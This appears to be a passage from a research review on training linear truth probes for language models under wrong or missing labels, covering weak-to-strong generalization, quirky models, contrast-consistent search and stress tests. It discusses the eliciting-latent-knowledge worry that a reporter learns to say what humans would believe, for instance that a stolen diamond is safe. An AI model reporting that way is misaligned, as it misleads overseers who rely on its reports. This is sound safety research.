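In the example of the 1,000 statements, the floor is zero and both kinds of label have a mean squared error of 0.8, because a fifth of them are off by 2. The belief-based error, B − T, is a linear function of the activation, so the probe reproduces all of it. With random flips, the probe reproduces only −0.4T, which has a mean square of 0.16. Its fitted score is then 0.6T instead of T, which still has the right sign for every statement. Li and Cai prove that, for a given label error, the probe's error can in general lie anywhere between the floor and the floor plus the labels' entire error.

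Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had seen the same pattern in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in an experiment that holds the error rate fixed. They took activations for SciQ, a set of science questions, from a mid-sized model of the GPT-4 family. They trained a weak probe on only the first *k* coordinates, used it to label 13,000 further examples, and trained a logistic regression probe on all the coordinates with those labels. The full probe can reproduce the weak probe exactly, and it was hardly more accurate than the weak probe. It agreed with the weak labels more often than those labels were right, so it must have copied some of their errors. When they flipped correct labels at random instead, up to the weak probe's error rate, the full probe became much more accurate than its labels.

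Another experiment combined random and systematic errors by adding random flips to the labels from a weak probe with 300 coordinates. The full probe was about as accurate as the weak probe's labels had been before the flips. It removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the formula predicts.

Labels from a separate network fall in between, because a probe can reproduce only some of that network's errors. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label 40,000 photographs, then used those labels to train linear probes on the activations of newer networks. The probes closed about half the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and that of probes trained on correct labels. At the other extreme, they fine-tuned whole models instead of probes and ended every prompt with a sentence stating the weak label, which made the label as easy to read as the belief coordinate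 in the example. These models closed an average of 0.2% of the corresponding gap, compared with about 20% without the added sentence.

Probes are more often compared with the model's own answers than with the labels they were trained on, which is a different test. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) trained probes on correct answers. The probes judged factual claims from the CREAK dataset with 71.0% accuracy, compared with 50.4% for the language model itself, GPT-J. The paper attributes much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. Because the labels were the standard of correctness, this result doesn't show whether a probe can correct wrong labels.

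### How much the probe can represent

In Li and Cai's formula, a more flexible probe has a lower floor and a larger reproducible error. Restricting the probe helps if the restriction removes more of the errors than of the concept. In the example, a probe trained on belief labels would get every statement right if it could use only the truth coordinate, but only 80% right if it could use only the belief coordinate, so the benefit depends on knowing which part of the activation to keep.

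Theorists have mostly studied this as a question about a strong model trained on a weaker one's labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations for the strong model's advantage as greater capacity than its labeller, heavier or different regularisation, and training that stops before the model has learned the errors. Greater capacity can help by lowering the floor. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows analytically that a small nonlinear network trained on plentiful labels from a linear one corrects wrong labels early in training, and reports observing that further training can make the network worse again. Linear probes are less able to do this, but the example above behaves the same way when *a* exceeds 1.29.

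When there are fewer training examples than dimensions, a probe's flexibility is a problem for random errors too, because a probe that fits every flipped label doesn't average out the errors. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) gives a sense of how much this matters at realistic sizes. It trained linear probes on Llama-2-70B with 160 science and mathematics questions, from either high school or college level, and tested them on college questions. The training labels for college questions had twice the error rate of those for high-school questions. Once the error rates reached 10% for high-school questions and 20% for college questions, the probes trained on high-school questions did better, even though the test questions were harder than the ones they were trained on.

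*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether restricting a probe to a few features makes it more robust to wrong labels. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which represent an activation as a short list of active features from a large learned dictionary, many of them interpretable. The paper compared a probe that could use only 128 of these features with logistic regression on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. Both were trained on 113 datasets after between 0 and 50% of the training labels had been flipped at random. The restricted probe had no meaningful advantage on average at any flip rate.

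The result was different for errors that Kantamneni and colleagues had not introduced themselves. CoLA is a dataset of English sentences labeled for grammatical acceptability. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels. An earlier check with human judges had found 13%, so some of the disagreement may come from the models' mistakes. Logistic regression trained on the original labels agreed with the vote about as often as those labels did, which suggests that it could reproduce many of the errors.

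On the sentences the vote counted as mislabelled, logistic regression did worst, the probe with 128 features did better, and a single feature that responds to ungrammatical text did best. The more restricted a probe was, the less it copied the labelling errors. But all three had about the same accuracy overall, so the restricted probes must have lost on the correctly labelled sentences roughly what they gained on the mislabelled ones.

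### Labels from other models

Researchers increasingly get their labels from another model. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that first use a linear layer, in effect one linear probe per concept, to convert frozen activations into scores for concepts such as "striped". They trained the layer on synthetic pictures of coloured, textured shapes with known correct labels, either flipping 25% of those labels at random or replacing them with labels from one of three image models.

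| Source of the training labels | Agreement with those labels | Accuracy on the true concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, 25% flipped at random | 75% | 98% |
| CLIP | 79% | 56% |
| DINOv3 | 85% | 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% |

A researcher without the correct labels would see only the middle column and choose DINOv3. The comparison is less controlled than that of Burns and colleagues because the image models' error rates were not fixed at 25%. However, Schmalwasser and colleagues also measured the correlation between label errors and individual activations, and found a clear correlation for Grounding DINO and effectively none for the random flips.

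The experiment supports the theory's prediction about accuracy but not its prediction about direction. The directions learned from all four sets of labels had almost no overlap with the reference direction for the concept, with a cosine similarity of 0.02 even for random flips. This is compatible with 98% accuracy because many directions can separate the same examples in a high-dimensional space.

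With more than two classes, label errors can change the direction that separates one class from the others, even if the errors are independent of the activations. With two classes, such errors change only the length of the vector that separates them. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) corrupted 20% of the labels in a text-classification dataset, either by spreading the wrong labels over the options or by changing each to the option most easily confused with the right one. A linear classifier on word frequencies lost 6.9 percentage points with the spread-out errors and 10.1 with the confusable ones. A fine-tuned neural encoder lost 3.4 and 7.4, though from one run each. In the confusable case, the examples labelled "A" are a mixture of A and one similar class, so the mean for A moves towards that class and the direction that separates A from the others turns.

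Relabelling data with a trained probe can also turn random errors into systematic ones. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) analyses a linear classifier whose weights are the average of label times activation, with labels flipped at random. The classifier's predictions are usually more accurate than those labels, but their errors depend on the activation because they come from error in the estimated direction. A second probe trained on these predictions could reproduce them exactly, including the errors. So even when the new labels are more accurate, less of their error may average out in training.

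The share of conflict cases also matters. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse a linear model on fixed features that learns from a weaker model's labels. A minority of examples break a correlation, such as photos of cows in a desert. If this minority makes up the same share of both models' training data, the new model always outperforms the weaker model given enough labels. If the shares differ, the new model may not outperform the weaker one however many labels it gets, and the expected gain tends to fall with the square of the difference.

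A researcher cannot tell from the activations and the suspect labels alone whether a trained model is better or worse than its labeller. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the activations, the labels and everything a researcher could compute from them are identical, yet the model is better than its labeller in one and worse in the other. Telling the cases apart requires some labels from a source the researcher has independent reason to trust.

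## When the labels repeat human misconceptions

In the example of the 1,000 statements, the annotators' errors did harm because the network represented what people believe as well as what is true. Truth labels often come from people, so it matters whether real models also represent both. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center gave the best-known argument that models might, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They argued that a system trained on human answers could learn to predict what people would say instead of reporting what it represents as true. They had in mind systems far more capable than those of 2021.

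### Translating or simulating

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, takes a camera recording and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter by watching videos and supplying the answers. The argument then has five premises:

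1. The predictor represents facts that the video does not show. If a thief tampers with the camera, the predictor has to take the tampering into account to get the later video right.
2. People can answer reliably only about situations they understand, so the training examples come from those situations.
3. Two very different reporters fit these examples. A *direct translator* finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts the answer into words. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.
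4. On every example that people label correctly, the two reporters give the same answer and have the same loss. Where people are wrong, the human simulator matches the label and the direct translator does not, so training favours the simulator.
5. Nothing else about training reliably favours the direct translator.

If all five hold, the reporter may say that the diamond is safe whenever a theft would fool a person watching the video.

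Christiano and colleagues spend most of their report on the fifth premise. Penalising complicated reporters, the obvious remedy, works only while the translator is simpler than the simulator. The simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while the translator only needs a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. That dictionary gets longer as the predictor's way of describing the world becomes less like ours, but the model of human reasoning stays the same size. For a large enough predictor, the penalty would favour the simulator.

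Someone could collect better data by operating the vault, trying to fool a second person, and then labeling the video herself. This rules out a reporter that copies the second person's conclusions, but not one that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts. Such a reporter would still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands.

These objections come from a deliberately pessimistic method. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible system on which it fails, so their argument shows only that a strategy may fail. They also say it is not obvious which reporter the training would produce.

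"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats wrong labels as the easier part of the problem, even though a human simulator, a reporter that predicts what a human would answer, can copy any systematic error. If training with perfect labels favoured the translator, which reports what the model itself knows, it would also tolerate a few mistakes, and researchers could try to find and relabel the few examples that pull the reporter towards simulation. The tolerance might be small, though. For a reporter that needs 10,000 examples, the paper expresses confidence only about error rates well below 1 in 10,000, and truth datasets with human labels have far higher error rates.

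### The argument applied to a linear probe

A linear probe is too simple to work out what a person would conclude, so it can act as a human simulator only if the network has already computed that conclusion, or something close to it, and represents it along some direction. Christiano and colleagues consider a reporter that uses the predictor's own model of people, but they set the case aside because a large reporter could build such a model itself, which a linear probe cannot do.

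Complexity also stops mattering, because every direction takes the same number of weights. The outcome depends on how strongly and cleanly the network represents truth and opinion. In the earlier example, the activations are (aT, B), where *a* is the strength of truth relative to belief. If people are right about every training statement, both the difference of means and logistic regression follow truth on new conflict cases when *a* exceeds 1. If the labels follow belief and people are wrong about 1% of the statements, the threshold for the difference of means rises only to 1.01. As in the human-simulator argument, a single true statement that people disbelieve, and therefore label false, is enough to make logistic regression without regularisation follow belief on all conflict cases, whatever *a* is.

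The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a way to detect a human simulator. Since the simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, its activations should help another model predict what people will say. A linear probe produces only a score, so the corresponding check would be whether, among statements with the same truth value, the score predicts what people believe.

### Do models represent what people believe?

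There is good reason to expect a language model to keep track of both the right answer and the popular one. It learns to predict text written by people, who repeat misconceptions, so tracking both should help it.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) works out part of this reasoning in a toy world. Every subject has one correct attribute, and each training text gives attributes for two subjects. In some texts, random wrong attributes replace the correct ones. Using the first statement to infer which kind of text it is helps a model predict the second, and models trained in this world learn to separate true from false linearly. Because the false attributes are random, the models can't learn to predict them. With popular misconceptions, many writers give the same wrong answer, often in texts that are otherwise accurate. Learning that answer as well would improve a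 model's predictions, but the toy world doesn't test whether a model would learn it.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested Llama 3.3 70B on outdated beliefs. Their 15 personas were ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five generic period characters. For each persona, Claude wrote 120 false statements that the persona would have believed, such as that light waves travel through the luminiferous aether, and 120 false statements on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. Because all the statements are false, a probe that separates the two groups must be using something other than truth value. Such a probe's direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with that of a truth probe.

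This is consistent with the model representing endorsement separately from truth, but the cosine is weak evidence for it. In a space with 8,192 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.01. Schmalwasser and colleagues also found, using concept probes, that even two directions for the same concept can have almost no overlap.

Sturgeon and colleagues trained a truth probe on Marks and Tegmark's statements and then had the model play each persona. After fine-tuning on in-character answers, the model identified itself as the persona 98% of the time, but the truth scores of the persona's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. For all 15 personas, these scores rose slightly relative to those of statements the persona would have rejected. The opinions the model expressed therefore had little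 effect on the scores of a truth probe trained on factual labels. But almost nobody holds these beliefs now, and the model's training data probably contains more texts debunking the aether than defending it. The results could differ for misconceptions that are still common.

The most specific evidence concerns mistakes in school mathematics. Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, trained linear probes to identify the misconception behind a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. For example, when the problem is to solve 2n + 3 ≤ 3n − 7, the dataset attributes the wrong option 2 ≤ n to using an operation where its inverse is needed. In six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the probes picked the correct misconception out of 23 in 41–47% of cases, compared with 9.6% for always guessing the most common one. The test questions came from topics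 that did not appear in training.

When Kavuri and colleagues gave the models the question without an answer option, the probes still scored 40–45%. This could mean that models anticipate likely errors while processing the question. But a probe given only the question makes the same prediction for all of that question's wrong options, so it may just detect a type of question that tends to go with a certain mistake. Kavuri and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the result.

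Misconceptions also became readable in earlier layers than correctness did, in all six models. This is weak evidence that probes can read human error more easily than truth, because the models hardly represented correctness at all. Probes for correctness were 74–79% accurate, and always answering "incorrect" gets 75%. The comparison also measures each property against its own best layer, so it shows how early a property becomes readable but not how clearly. The labels record which mistake produces an option, not how many people make it, because the public dataset leaves out how often students chose each answer. A representation of "this option comes from using the wrong operation" could help a probe copy annotators who make that mistake, but it isn't a representation of what most people would say.

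### Models with a built-in misconception

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by training the misconceptions into the models. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentions Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, and he thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. They used 12 such datasets and eight base models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, which made 96 "quirky" models. In several datasets, the prompt asks what Bob *thinks*, so a model that gives the wrong answer is correctly predicting the opinion of someone with a misconception.

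In the main experiment, Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts that mention Alice, where the correct answer and the model's output agree. A probe can therefore fit the labels by tracking either one. They then tested the probes on prompts that mention Bob, where the two differ. This is the situation in the fourth premise when people make no mistakes, except that the alternative to tracking the truth is tracking what the model is about to output. In a harder version, they trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

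For each probe, Mallen and colleagues report how much of the AUROC gap between two reference probes it recovers. The higher-scoring reference probe is trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts, and the lower-scoring one on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. On the hard questions, their average AUROCs are 0.87 and 0.53.

| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
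| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |

To make a contrast pair, the researchers append each of the two possible answers to the prompt, then give the probe both activations. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. Two other methods, which find a direction without truth labels, recovered 66% in the first test and 54% in the second.

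So the probes mostly followed the truth even though the model's output didn't, but the choice of layer mattered a lot. In the middle layers, probes gave Alice's answers in Bob's contexts, while in later layers they sometimes switched to the answer the model was about to output. To pick a layer without looking at Bob's contexts, Mallen and colleagues take the earliest one whose AUROC on held-out Alice examples is above chance (0.5) by at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best layer reaches 0.90, they use the first to reach 0.88. All the figures in the table come from layers chosen this way.

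The rule needs no information about Bob, but the researchers proposed it partly because middle layers had done better in these same models, so the figures may slightly overstate its performance. By contrast, *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) fits probes at every layer but mainly reports the last one, because that layer gathers the most context for the prediction. Relying on the last layer to find the truth would be risky in a quirky model.

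The main experiment used only correct labels, so the effect of wrong labels has to be seen in the baseline. On Bob's hard questions, a logistic regression probe on the final layer had an AUROC of about 0.86 when trained on correct labels in his contexts, almost the same as in Alice's. Probes on the same layer trained on Bob's answers averaged 0.53. For subtraction and squaring they fell to 0.37 and 0.26, well below chance, because Bob rejects the correct result and accepts a particular wrong one. In these two cases the probe learned the misconception from its labels, as expected from the human-simulator argument, although the truth was available in the same activations.

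Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's answers and tested them in Alice's contexts. These probes did not switch to tracking the model's output either, which suggests that the model represents Bob's answer even when the prompt doesn't mention him. If so, a linear probe can detect a systematic misconception even when the model answers correctly.

Probes can also help detect when a model is answering in an unusual way, whichever answer the probes follow, though this does not identify the right answer. Mallen and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the probe outputs from all layers on Alice's easy questions and flagged examples far from its centre. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, although it was fitted without any of Bob's examples.

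It is uncertain how far the results apply to real misconceptions, because fine-tuning installed all the errors. Most of the models received only a small update to their weights, and the same fine-tuning trained them to answer correctly when Alice appeared, which could have strengthened the representation that the probes found. When Mallen and colleagues updated all the weights instead, the share recovered by the best probe in the harder test fell from 76% to 69% (excluding the largest model). A model that absorbed a misconception during pre-training may not also have learned the truth. The models also didn't learn every error they were taught. On the datasets about capital cities and authors, the AUROCs for Bob's answers and Alice's were so similar that the share recovered means little.

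Mallen and colleagues also mention a more worrying case, in which a model never tracks the truth, even on easy questions, but uses some other method that happens to give true answers wherever people can check. No probe trained on the checkable questions would reveal this, and an experiment in which Alice is always right cannot reproduce it.

### Weaker models in place of people

Later in 2023, OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* replaced the human annotators with a weaker model. One failure Burns and colleagues looked for was the human simulator, where a strong model might learn to predict its supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. In the probe experiments, they trained a probe on a weak model's activations with correct labels, then used its predictions as labels to train a probe on a stronger model's activations. The results resembled those from fine-tuning whole models, where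 the strong model was nearly always more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

Larger models also copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. If the same were true of human errors, the problem would shrink as models improved.

Burns and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Pre-training makes a model good at predicting what people say, but nothing in it teaches GPT-4 to predict the mistakes of a much smaller model. GPT-4 therefore probably lacks a clear representation of the labeller's opinion, which a linear human simulator needs. When they supplied one by stating the weak label in the prompt, the strong models learned little beyond the labels. They also tested a loss term that rewards the model for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the label. This raised the share of the gap recovered to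 about 80% on the original tasks, but only to about 5% with the label in the prompt.

They found a milder version of the same effect when they mislabelled the longest examples in a dataset, matching the weak model's usual error rate. Length is easy for a model to represent, and the strong models learned these errors much faster than the weak model's own.

Training on flawed labels damaged the models' answers more than their representations. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned strong models on weak labels, then fitted linear probes with correct ones. The probes averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 72% on the original models, so the fine-tuning had made the correct answer easier to read from the representation. Similarly, the truth stayed readable in Bob's contexts in the quirky models, although the model had learned to say something else there. In both cases, reading the truth required correct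 labels.

Since then, researchers have mostly tried to explain which errors a strong model corrects. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the strong model's error and traces its main limits to the weak model's quality and the training objective.

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) comes closest to a practical test. It compares the main directions of variation in the weak supervisor's and the strong model's activations to find what the strong model can learn and the weak one can't. It uses this comparison to derive a measure that requires no labels. The measure predicted trends in the strong model's performance in experiments on molecules and on five language tasks with 52 language models. But it requires activations from both models, and human annotators don't have activations of this kind. Applying it to their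 misconceptions would require a stand-in, such as a model trained to predict the annotators' answers.

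## Fitting a probe without the suspect labels

If wrong labels can turn a probe towards human opinion, one remedy is to fit the probe without them. Some researchers use no labels and search for a direction that has the properties that truth should have. Others keep labels only for questions that people answer reliably. Both methods avoid the wrong labels but require an assumption about how the network represents truth.

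### Contrast-consistent search

A year before OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed using logic in place of labels. Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so their probabilities should add up to one. The paper's method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses contrast pairs made from yes–no questions, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", without any information about which version is true.

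The most obvious difference between the two activations, x⁺ and x⁻, is the last word. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability p, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

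The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, so a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything minimises it. The second term, the confidence loss, is 0.25 for that probe, but it is zero for a probe that outputs 0 for everything. The sum of the two terms is lowest when one version gets 1 and the other gets 0.

The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe that swaps true and false in every pair fits just as well. Burns and colleagues choose whichever reading scores better on the test labels. This uses only one bit of information from the labels, but the reported accuracy then can't fall below 50%. They also describe how a researcher could in principle identify the "true" end without labels, using the logic of conjunctions.

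Across ten datasets and five language models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, calibrated so that each answer came up half the time, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained on correct labels. The datasets covered tasks such as sentiment, topics and common sense, and all had equal numbers of each label.

Burns and colleagues also tried to separate what a model represents from what it outputs, by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect on the models, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar text rather than the wrong answers. The result also depended on where they read the activations. In the decoder, the half of the network that produces the answer, the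 accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

### Other features pass the same test

CCS relies on few features other than truth being consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the loss does not single out truth. A probe can give probability *h* to the "Yes" version of a question and 1 − *h* to the "No" version, where *h* is 1 if the question has some arbitrary property, such as an even number of letters, and 0 if it doesn't. The two probabilities sum to one and one of them is zero, so the loss is zero for any such property. The paper also proves that, once a small asymmetry in the original formula is corrected, flipping both of a probe's probabilities for any set of questions leaves the loss unchanged.

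These theorems allow any probe, but a linear probe can find a property only if the network represents it in a suitable way. The probe needs a feature that flips between the two versions of a question, because a feature that stays the same pushes both scores in the same direction. Whether the answer is true flips between the versions, and so does whether it agrees with an opinion quoted before it.

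The earlier example of activations (aT, B) illustrates this, with T still the truth of a statement and B now +1 if some character agrees with it and −1 if not. The two versions of a question have opposite values of both T and B, so every linear probe without a constant term satisfies the consistency loss exactly. Almost every direction also brings the confidence loss to zero once the weights are large enough. Truth and opinion therefore satisfy the training objective equally well, and the direction the probe learns depends on its starting weights and on which feature is more salient, meaning it accounts for more of the variation in the activations.

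Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, with 50 random starts for each method. Besides CCS, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the pair differences vary most, and k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters. With ordinary prompts, all three methods were good at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on sentiment dropped to 50%. PCA and k-means mostly identified the added word instead, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy.

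For a more realistic distractor, they added an invented expert's opinion, chosen at random for each review. All three methods then predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt encouraged this to some extent, since it included a statement that everyone agrees with the expert and copies her answers. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one in the answer. So the experiment doesn't show that the model represents her beliefs, but either way the probes had stopped tracking sentiment.

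In a subtler version, the prompt described a character who names the topic of a text correctly unless it is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism, but it did not give her answer to the question at hand. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer, as she would, although they differed from the other probes only in their starting weights. PCA and k-means stayed accurate. Burns and colleagues' procedure was to keep the run with the lowest loss out of ten, but according to the theorems, a lower loss does not indicate that a probe has found the truth.

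Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the right answers could still be read from the activations. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model with extra training to follow instructions, were less affected. They matched the expert's opinion only when she repeated it several times, and they were accurate about companies whatever the character thought.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist in methods after CCS, because a language model would benefit from representing the beliefs of many groups and famous people, which are also roughly consistent. Adding more rules of logic would exclude "Banana" but not the opinions of a coherent person.

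Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that the consistency loss, the logical part of the CCS loss, contributes surprisingly little to accuracy. On five datasets where CCS does well with Llama-2-7B, the full loss gave 87–100% accuracy, the confidence loss alone 81–100%, and the consistency loss alone only 60–70%. The consistency loss alone favours directions along which the activations hardly vary, since every probability there is near 0.5 and any two sum to about one. The confidence loss favours high-variance directions, which is useful when truth is the most salient difference but harmful when something else is.

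Schouten and Bloem instead measure consistency relative to how much the activations vary along a direction. Their measure has an exact solution that does not depend on random starting weights, and it performs about as well as CCS. With it, the probe would not have picked out the anti-capitalist character's opinions in some runs but not others. It could still have picked them out in every run, though, because agreement with her flips between the two versions as cleanly as truth does.

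In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) propose a different normalisation. They note that subtracting the "Yes" and "No" averages removes the most salient difference between the versions, and that CCS implicitly assumes the next most salient difference is knowledge. They sort the pairs into clusters and subtract the averages within each cluster. If the clusters separate "Banana" from "Shed", this removes the effect of the word. But if the clusters happened to separate questions by their correct answer, it would also remove truth.

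### Training only on easy questions

The second approach, easy-to-hard generalisation, keeps labels where people are reliable and relies on the probe to carry over to questions where they are not. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase and colleagues gave models easy examples, hard examples or none, and tested them on hard questions. They report

(Easy − None) / (Hard − None),

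where each term is accuracy on the hard questions. A value of 100% means that easy examples helped as much as hard ones. They defined difficulty in several ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. With up to ten examples in the prompt of Llama-2-70B, the values ranged from 72% to 100%.

Some of these values are very uncertain because the examples did not raise accuracy much. On a set of high-school and college science questions, ten examples improved overall accuracy from 48% to 57%. The value for the college questions was 97%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 59 percentage points. For grade-school science it was 96%, plus or minus 10. Hase and colleagues also tried larger gaps in difficulty. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the benefit and third-grade examples recovered 57%. These figures come from prompting. The researchers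 also trained linear probes, but found consistently high values only for prompting and fine-tuning.

To explain the results, Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples lead a model to use a representation of truthfulness that applies at every level of difficulty. But on easy questions, truth coincides with many other things. The true answer to a third-grade science question is also what most adults believe, what appears in textbooks and what the model is about to output, so a probe could be tracking any of these instead of truth.

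The hard test questions distinguish between some of these candidates but not all. College physics questions have trustworthy labels only because experts know the answers, so a probe for expert opinion would also score perfectly on them. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that nobody can label reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems. The quirky models in the previous section were a stricter test because a probe could have tracked a wrong answer instead of the truth. Probes trained on easy questions still mostly tracked the truth.

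"Easy" can also mean different things for people and models. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated difficulty from the answers of more than 4,000 language models per dataset, using a formula from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer is σ(ability − difficulty). These scores correlated only weakly with most human measures of difficulty, such as grade level. They also divided each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels and fine-tuned models on one level at a time. The benefit shrank as the training and test levels grew further apart, and sometimes models did worse than before fine-tuning.

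This is only indirect evidence about probes, because fine-tuning can change what a model is able to do, but it matters for choosing the training questions. Researchers would pick questions that people find easy, because those have reliable labels, but some of them may be hard for the model. On those questions the model may not represent the truth at all, and the labels would match only features that correlate with the truth.

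### Three stress tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both approaches under harder conditions. They argue that earlier evaluations were too easy in three ways: truth was the most salient feature, the training sets were balanced, and every question had an answer the model could give. They built datasets that lack each of these properties and ran the following methods on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

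| Method | Labels used for training | How it scores a statement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | None | The model's preference for "True" over "False" |
| Bootstrapped prompt | None | The same, with the model's earlier answers as examples in the prompt |
| CCS or PCA | None | A direction fitted to contrast pairs |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Number comparisons | A direction fitted to the easy labels |
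| Combined probe | Number comparisons | A direction fitted to both the CCS loss and the easy labels |
| Consensus ensemble | None | 128 or 256 directions, each with its sign set to agree with the rest |
| Easy-weighted ensemble | Number comparisons | The same number of directions, weighted by their AUROC on the easy labels |

The last three rows correspond to the paper's two "hopes". One is that at least one of many salient directions will represent truth. The other is that unlabelled hard examples can supply the candidates and easy labels can eliminate the wrong ones. The comparison also includes prompts and probes with correct labels as upper limits. The unsupervised probes also benefit from labels, because Canavan and colleagues choose the sign that gives the higher AUROC and use the layer where CCS works best on the unmodified mathematics problems.

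**Features more salient than truth.** In the first test, the methods had to pick the better of two solutions to a grade-school mathematics problem. Canavan and colleagues added a sentence reporting a professor's answer, which matched one of the solutions at random. Most methods' scores fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered scores by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues infer that the professor's opinion is the most salient of the three features to the model. The cluster-based normalisation made no appreciable difference on this dataset.

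They also used text that contained competing features from the start. LIAR is a collection of political statements labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the prompt was about factual correctness, the predictions of every method except the PCA ensembles matched the political leaning labels better than the correctness labels. This includes the easy-to-hard probe, although its number comparisons had no political content. One possible reason is that an 8-billion-parameter model lacks the facts needed to judge many of these statements, so a probe had little information about their truth to detect.

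That explanation doesn't work for a set of online comments, where the answers are in the text. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, the predictions from every method except the bootstrapped prompt matched the toxicity labels at least about as well as they matched the labels for sexually explicit content. The PCA ensembles failed here, although they had worked for the political statements.

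The weighting shows how a distractor can still influence an easy-weighted ensemble. A direction that ranks all the easy statements correctly gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of one at chance, but if the other 255 directions are at chance, it has only 37% of the total weight. Directions with more variance also contribute larger scores, but rescaling all the directions to equal variance made the results worse on the problems with the professor.

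**Unbalanced training sets.** The second test varied the share of correct or safe examples. In many applications the interesting cases are rare, such as malicious commands among ordinary ones. Such imbalance should be a problem for any method that subtracts the "Yes" and "No" averages. If every claim in the training set is correct, all the "Yes" versions are true and all the "No" versions are false, so truth matches the last word exactly and the subtraction removes both. If a share *q* of the claims is correct, the subtraction leaves 4q(1 − q) of the variance that truth would have in a balanced set, which is about 4% when 99% of the claims are correct.

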